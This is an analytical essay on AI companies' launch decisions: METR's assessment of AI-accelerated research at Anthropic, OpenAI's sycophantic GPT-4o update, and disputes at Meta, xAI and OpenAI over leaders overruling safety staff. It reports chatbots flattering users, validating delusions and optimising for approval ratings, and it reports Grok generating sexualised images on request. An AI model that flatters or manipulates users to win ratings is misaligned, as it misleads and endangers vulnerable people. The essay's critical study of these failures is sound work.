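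By August the issue was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of that month's Risk Report with what METR disclosed about the private one. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

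Both descriptions are accurate, but the public wording left out the company's own doubt, and a threshold at exactly two gives the difference between 1.97 and 2 more weight than the measurement can support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning.

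In its August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). These labels don't show how much the risk has increased.

In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged the risk from automated research to be low. One reason it gave was that the model was still well below the ability of its human researchers and engineers. The 16 staff had made the same kind of comparison in February, but against a beginner rather than the whole research staff.

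METR published its larger study on 5 November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two lies well inside that interval. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

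METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. That would easily meet the requirement that automation plausibly be a large part of the reason. But the 80% is also a judgement, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

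Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Still, the measure has one clear advantage over the February survey, because METR could calculate its own figure from Anthropic's data, while recounting the survey responses could not show how far below 50% staff had put the chance.

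Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days later and decided that it, too, hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes this, citing METR's new estimate. In an earlier assessment, dated 23 September and included in the system card, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's view, because a model can double the pace of research without replacing everyone who does it. METR considered the model a substantial step forward, partly because of its results on a task about training a small language model quickly. METR also used a questionnaire completed by Anthropic and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, so the outside evaluation drew on staff judgement too.

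METR is also having difficulty with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reviewed publicly available models later that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's decisions about thresholds "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and people decide whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the threshold for new biological weapons. In one exercise behind that finding, 13 of 16 participants working on a virus that infects bacteria thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days,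 up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have changed the decision. Anthropic could publicly state such a threshold before it tests its next model. It might choose badly and later have to explain why it was overriding the threshold, but readers would know it had done so.

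## The ChatGPT update where metrics overruled testers

Anthropic came to rely on staff judgement because the test results were no longer clear. OpenAI, by contrast, had clear and favourable test results for the ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and it followed them although some of its expert testers were uneasy. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the next Monday.

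The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the episode, reports that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

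### A new reward for pleasing users

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers with several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the updated model behaves.

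For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, with good reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Willison was surprised only that the company hadn't done this sooner, because it had collected the ratings for a couple of years. But people also like answers that agree with them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites earlier research in which affirming answers got higher ratings, both from people and from the models that companies train to predict people's preferences. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as a shift from helping customers to pleasing them immediately.

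The update's changes included fresher data and better use of memory, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, points out that changes made together can interact in unexpected ways.

In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by one point (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). Three changes then each shift eight percentage points of weight from the primary signal to user ratings. With any one of these changes alone, the honest answer still wins by 0.6 points. With all three, the primary signal has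 56% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

A narrow win like that can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mathematically, with a term for optimisation pressure. The higher the pressure, the further training pushes the model from its original behaviour towards whatever scores well.

The developers of another chatbot had a similar problem with user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, and often skipped it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter more and ask fewer clarifying questions. The team did not use the ratings as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It kept them as one of several scores for ranking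 candidate answers, which limited the damage they could do.

### Four checks and what they missed

Before launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations.** OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but the company later concluded that these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.
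- **Vibe checks.** Some of the experienced model designers who tried the update thought it felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style.
- **Safety evaluations.** The tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
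- **A small A/B test.** The few users who received the update early seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

The A/B test could not provide independent evidence about flattery, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings to judge whether it had improved. A model that pleased people at the expense of helping them would do well in both training and the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it.

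The safety tests had a different gap. They were designed to catch attackers, but a flattering model usually harms people with no bad intentions, such as someone who asks whether to quit their job on a whim.

OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, the former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing writes that the company definitely should have had tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

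A basic sycophancy test isn't hard to design. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief, and excludes mistakes the model would make anyway. A tester could therefore ask about each of several false claims twice, once neutrally and once as someone who believes it, and count how often the answer changes. This wouldn't catch every kind of flattery, but it would have given the people who were uneasy a number to cite.

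### The decision to launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account of the update. The New York Times based it on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Staff called the winner HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

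The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. It found HH too prone to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update despite the good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI has since called this "the wrong call" and accepted that the testers had noticed a problem its other measures missed.

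The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference matters because a warning about behaviour that the company's own rules forbid is a stronger reason to stop a launch than a vague feeling that something is off.

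OpenAI also presents the choice as one between launching the update and withholding it. But it could have delayed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for the answers that bothered them, and checked how often the model produced similar ones. The company expected the update to be subtle, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

OpenAI doesn't name the person who made the decision, writing only that "we" decided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but not who gave the final approval. Altman announced the release on X and said it had improved the model's personality. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. Even if that is true in general, it doesn't establish that he saw the testers' concerns about this update.

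The episode is good evidence for listening to trained testers, but not for trusting a founder's taste. The specialists who noticed the problem had spent years shaping how ChatGPT talks. Altman showed no sign of sharing their unease in his announcement, though he may have just been promoting a new product. The case fits Ben Kuhn's view that taste is narrow, since running an AI company gives little practice at judging a chatbot's tone.

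It is also only one case, and the testers' value depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose they feel uneasy about 10 of 20 updates, and two of those 10 turn out to be harmful. Blocking all 10 would prevent two bad launches but also lose eight good ones. If the testers instead object to only three updates, including the same two, the company should nearly always listen. OpenAI could find out which situation it is in by following Kuhn's advice to record predictions and check them later.

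### How approval can rise while people come to harm

A/B tests usually report averages, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose OpenAI gives 100,000 people the old version of a model and another 100,000 a new version, and each person rates one answer. The old version gets a thumbs-up from 80% of its users, and the new one gets a thumbs-up from 84%.

Each group includes 100 people who are close to losing touch with reality. The old version tends to question their beliefs, and 50 of them give it a thumbs-up. The new version tells them they have made a great discovery, and 90 give it a thumbs-up. Over the following weeks, 20 of them stop sleeping, break with their families and end up in hospital.

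This harm looks like a small improvement in the results, because 40 of the extra 4,000 thumbs-up come from the people in danger. Even if all 100 of them had disliked the new version, approval would have been 83.9% instead of 84%, and nobody would have noticed. At the same rates, 100,000 out of 500 million users would end up in hospital.

Measuring how often people return can be even more misleading. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more. But a company that measures success by daily visits will count these users among its best results.

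A short test also misses harm that develops slowly. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Better measurement would have helped. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. When the company later analysed a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate shows that OpenAI could look for a small group that would not be visible in an average, though it doesn't show how many of those people ChatGPT had made worse.

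### What remained after the rollback

Users noticed the fault almost immediately after the update's release. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This is the kind of quick correction that supporters of iterative deployment have in mind.

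Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their article doesn't mention any objection from Model Behavior before GG's release, so the vibe check may have missed this milder sycophancy.

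Removing one reward signal probably couldn't have solved the whole problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* finds that models change their answers to match positions attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources that seem reliable. It argues that agreeing with a user's factual mistakes is probably part of a broader tendency to take in information from the conversation, with too much weight given to the user's view. A company can't train that tendency away entirely, because a useful chatbot has to use what people tell it.

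The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so few of these cases can be due to it alone. Such reports also can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) concerns a lawsuit about the weeks just after the rollback. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no previous mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him in May 2025 that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He says he spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days and asked for a reality check over 50 times, and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He began to doubt the theory after Google's Gemini put its chance of being true close to zero. The complaint cites an independent analysis that applied OpenAI's own detection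 tools to one long conversation and flagged 83% of ChatGPT's messages for excessive validation.

Brooks also alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to keep people talking, at the expense of safety. The Florida complaint makes a similar claim. OpenAI describes a mistake in weighing rewards, which wouldn't require any intention to hook vulnerable people. State authorities are pursuing the question. At least eight more states sued in October, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026), and 42 have demanded records on subjects including engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

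### The promise to listen next time

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

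The promise about qualitative signals is the most important one for testers, and the hardest to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention any launch that OpenAI later blocked on its testers' judgement alone. That is very weak evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, since the public rarely hears about updates that companies decide not to release. The promise also doesn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who weighs their objections against the metrics.

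There is better evidence that OpenAI changed how its models behave. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI could have made these improvements through new training and tests without giving the testers any more influence over launches.

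Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon came under pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing again. In October, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson says the company tracks whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. But a target like that would have made a version like HH even harder for managers to reject than it was in April.

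## When leaders overrule safety staff

OpenAI has never named the person who approved the flattering ChatGPT update over its testers' doubts. In three other disputes, colleagues or court opponents have pointed to the chief executive: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at xAI and Sam Altman at OpenAI. Most of the evidence comes from lawsuits and press investigations. An internal message shows what an employee believed at the time, while a claim in a lawsuit is only one side's argument. A court's finding carries more weight, but it may not address who overruled whom.

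### Meta's chatbots and the "Mark decision"

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots with a personality that users can talk to as a friend or romantic partner. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company a few months earlier over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and the lawsuit gave him access to staff emails and messages about the chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a filing in the case that quoted them. The filing became public on 26 January 2026.

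Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that creating under-18 romantic characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this because "it sexualizes minors." Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that teenagers might use the chatbot companions mainly for sexual conversations. All three were giving their professional judgement, and none of them cites a test of the chatbots in the messages Reuters quotes.

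Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with part of this. In a February 2024 message, an employee relayed his view that Meta should block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't have romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress "general principles of choice and non-censorship". He wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex.

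The dispute over parental controls is the clearest sign that Mark Zuckerberg overruled his staff. In March 2024 one employee told another that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also discussed work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be able to use.

That message is an employee's account of what managers said Zuckerberg had decided, and managers sometimes use the boss's name to end an argument. None of the documents cited in the filing were written by Zuckerberg. The attorney general nevertheless alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He added that even these documents showed Zuckerberg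 ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. Stone's reading of the February message is fair, but it doesn't address the claim about parental controls.

Meta's chatbots then appeared to break the limits Zuckerberg had reportedly set. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they included overtly sexualised underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta said the document was in error. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a company representative called the passages hypothetical examples rather than policy.

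Meta announced new parental controls in October 2025, about 19 months after the employees' exchange. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until a new version was ready. These changes gave staff much of what they had wanted, but came only after critical press coverage and a backlash in Congress.

### What the New Mexico court decided

The case went to trial in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in all. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The verdict concerned how Meta had treated and informed its users, so it doesn't establish who refused parental controls for chatbots.

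In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning they unreasonably interfered with rights the general public shares. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million towards young people's mental health. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) mostly concerns social media features and has only a few paragraphs on chatbots. Meta had argued at length that teenagers often get round its age checks, yet it expressed what Biedscheid called "exasperated surprise" that they misused its chatbots. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected", which supports the staff who had worried about it. His passages on chatbots don't mention Zuckerberg.

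Meta must now prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. This is stricter than Zuckerberg's reported position in February 2024, which was to block explicit conversations, perhaps only for younger teenagers. Meta must also stop adults from using chatbots to simulate or discuss romance or sex with a minor, a restriction close to the one Zuckerberg had reportedly wanted.

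The order may have little practical effect for some time. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, point out that it covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the measures, and that Meta plans to appeal. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The two sums total $942 million, about 0.06% of Meta's market value of roughly $1.5 trillion at the time of the verdict, and neither affects Zuckerberg's voting majority.

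### Grok's safeguards and Musk's part

Musk followed a product metric at xAI. The main account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, published in February 2026 by Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X, the social network, and obtained internal documents. Two people told them that Musk, who was constantly at xAI's offices after leaving his government post in May 2025, championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. This metric measures how long people spend talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Neither Musk nor xAI answered the reporters' questions.

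The company's own documents are the strongest part of this evidence. A waiver asked staff to agree to work with sexual and violent material. Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released a companion called Ani, with instructions to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Other companions had instructions to leave users "wanting more" and to restart stalled conversations. Such instructions would tend to raise user active seconds whether or not users benefited from the extra time.

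xAI also changed how it trained Grok. It had told staff who reviewed training material to skip sexual content, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but by summer 2025 it had relaxed that rule. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone in a photograph, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly breaking the law. X typically caught child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal ones, which wouldn't include a newly edited photograph. X's staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable* cites Australia's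 online safety regulator, which found that X had cut its safety engineers by 80% after Musk bought it.

In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X, so anyone with an account could use it. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. After the images caused a public scandal, Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement and the estimate could both be true, because an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

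Musk also said that Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state, and that xAI fixed any failure immediately. He said Grok would allow topless images of "imaginary adult humans" in the United States. That rule is much harder to enforce than a ban on nudity, because the filter has to detect whether the person is an adult and whether they are real. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that companies face "more gray areas" if they don't draw a hard line.

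There is less evidence about Musk's own role than about the company's conduct. He appeared to encourage the undressing trend in posts on X. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of his children, says he often showed her messages in which he told engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and indifferent to criticism. But she is fighting him for custody and, PBS reports, has sued over explicit images that Grok made of her. Siddiqui and colleagues cite no message showing that Musk rejected a specific warning from safety staff.

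The evidence of missing safety documentation is even weaker. According to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*, xAI filed no reports for 2024 with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse images from American technology companies. xAI may have found nothing to report, or may not have looked hard enough. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk admitted in court in 2026 that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. They are more commonly called system cards or model cards, so he may not have recognised the phrase.

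Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations into the images. The European Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", which was a reason to investigate, not a finding. X and xAI said they would block images of real people in revealing clothes where such images are illegal, but the reporters found that American users could still make such images in the Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

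Meanwhile, Grok rose into the top 10 free apps on Apple's App Store, and its daily downloads were 72% higher in early January than in early December. Musk boasted about the rankings and the growth in use. As with the flattering version of ChatGPT, the product metrics looked good when the harm was greatest.

### The dispute over OpenAI's safety board

Before the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before people outside the companies could use them. Former directors and executives have described three occasions when Altman or Microsoft allegedly bypassed the safety board or misreported its decisions.

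*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Their letter draws on press reports, but Microsoft's reversal makes this the best established of the three episodes. Since Microsoft ran the test, the complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell his directors about it.

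The third dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, and the main evidence is sworn testimony. In May 2026, the court hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI saw a deposition from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that, according to Murati, Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered, "No." TechYes (2026) adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department at the time. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker with identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had been dishonest about that launch, according to SarkariForms.

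Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked an expert on nonprofit boards to assume this was true, so the expert's disapproval is not evidence that it happened. The allegation also conflicts with a report by AI Directory, a small trade site, that Murati sent the model through the safety board anyway. If that is right, the model was reviewed, though Altman may have tried to skip the review or misunderstood whether one was necessary.

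Murati's testimony has limits of its own. She could say whether Altman's statement was accurate, but less easily whether he knew it was wrong. She also called her criticism of him "completely management related". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought her documents from the time "mostly confuse her own story."

The court never settled whether what Murati said about the safety board was true. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's original mission, and the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*).

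Musk, who runs a competitor, had an obvious interest in the outcome. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, a few months after the Grok scandal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that one witness, questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

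TechCrunch also calls the test in India one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. The later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, but this doesn't necessarily contradict TechCrunch's account. The directors relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had approved, so if they couldn't believe him, they couldn't oversee safety.

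### Whether there was a limit to break

| Company | What critics had to go on | Limit in place | Who decided | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Professional judgement | Zuckerberg's reported instructions | Zuckerberg, according to colleagues | Internal messages, none of them his |
| xAI | Knowledge of how X's filters worked | The law | Managers, with Musk's exact part unclear | Company documents and former employees |
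| OpenAI | What the safety board had and hadn't approved | A required approval | Microsoft in India; allegedly Altman in the other two cases | Microsoft's reversal and sworn testimony |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a leader set aside a numerical safety limit. xAI's written framework had such limits from August 2025, but they covered honesty and answers to restricted questions, not edits to photographs. If xAI had applied its limit of 1 in 20 to requests to undress people, a compliance rate of 90% would have been 18 times the limit.

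Meta could have turned Zuckerberg's reported instruction into a test. Suppose it had decided that no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations with a 14-year-old may become explicit. Adult testers posing as 14-year-olds could then try to draw the chatbot into explicit conversations. If they held 3,000 conversations and none became explicit, Meta could be about 95% confident that the true rate in conversations like theirs was below the limit. One explicit conversation would mean more testing, and 30 would mean the chatbot had clearly failed. Zuckerberg could still have launched it after that, but he would have had to overrule his own limit.

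The test wouldn't show whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. If a million teenagers each had one conversation a day, that rate would allow 1,000 explicit ones daily. A test also can't settle whether adults should be free to have racier conversations, which is mostly a question of values. Zuckerberg had a reasonable case for giving adults more choice than his safety staff wanted. The case for refusing parental controls is weaker, because they restrict only the children of parents who use them. Reuters quotes no reason for the refusal.

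When staff have only their judgement, much depends on who has to prove their case. In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg explained why he had lifted a temporary ban on Instagram filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, quotes him saying that he cared about not restricting how people express themselves, and that he hadn't found the "anecdotal examples" convincing as "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful." Staff can rarely provide clear evidence of harm before a launch, because nobody has used the product yet. Requiring it is still sensible for a feature that looks harmless, since almost anything might upset someone. But if the founder also decides whether to collect better evidence, he can keep the question open for as long as he likes.

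Measuring a harm doesn't ensure that a company will fix it, either. In June 2019 Meta staff studied which Instagram accounts the company's software recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, and found that 26% belonged to teenagers. The court doesn't describe any fixed response that this finding triggered. Biedscheid credited Meta with significant improvements during the lawsuit, but in 2026 he still thought it necessary to forbid the company from recommending any minor's account to an adult stranger.

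He had to choose enforceable limits himself. He refused New Mexico's request for changes to Meta's algorithms partly because the proposals were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." A safety team that asks a founder to make a chatbot "safer" has the same problem, because the founder can agree and then change very little.

OpenAI's safety board shows that a limit doesn't have to be a number to be useful. Toner could compare what Altman had said with what the board had approved, and Murati could ask the head of legal whether he had given the advice Altman described. An employee at Meta who heard "Mark decision" had no such record to check, and even the person who had pushed for parental controls could only report that the answer was no.

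## When judgement can be trusted and when measurement can

At OpenAI and Meta, later events supported staff whose warnings rested on judgement alone. But people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so a few famous cases can't show how often judgement is right. Economists have compared founders with hired managers across thousands of companies and studied what happens when start-ups run experiments. Psychologists have worked out when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

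### Founders and share prices

The best-known evidence for founders comes from the stock market. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) examined 2,327 large US companies between 1992 and 2002, including 361 that founders ran for at least part of that time. An investor who held equal amounts of every founder-run company would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark predicts, or 10.7% with more money in the larger companies. The advantage fell to 4.4% after Fahlenbrach adjusted for industry, company age and the chief executive's shareholding, among other factors. Founder-run companies also spent up to 22% more on research and development.

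A more recent master's thesis, Pettersson and Zymeri's *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value* (2026), found no such advantage among 1,578 US companies from 2010 to 2024. Investors valued founder-run companies more highly relative to their assets, but after adjustments, those companies' shares earned no more than others, and perhaps slightly less. The two results are compatible if investors have learned to pay extra for founders, since someone who pays a high price for a good company earns an ordinary return.

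Both samples leave out many founders who failed. Fahlenbrach started from lists of the largest US companies, so a founder's company had to succeed before it could be included. Pettersson and Zymeri followed the same companies for all 15 years, which excluded any that collapsed during that time.

Leaving failed companies out of a comparison can reverse its result. Suppose 100 founders and 100 hired managers each run a company worth $100 million. The founders take more risks, so 40 of their companies go bankrupt and the other 60 grow to $150 million. Only 10 of the managers' companies go bankrupt, and the rest grow to $110 million. Among the survivors, the founders' companies are worth $40 million more than the managers'. But if the bankrupt companies are counted as worth nothing, the founders' companies average $90 million and the managers' $99 million.

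### Who stays and who leaves

Even a complete sample would have a second problem, because founders don't stay or leave at random. A founder may stay because the company has excellent prospects, and such a company would do well under almost anyone. Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, divides the performance gap between founder-run and other companies into the founder's effect and the difference that would have existed anyway. For example, founder-run companies might earn 12% while others earn 8%. If the founder-run companies would have earned 11% under hired managers, the founders account for one percentage point of the gap and selection accounts for the other three.

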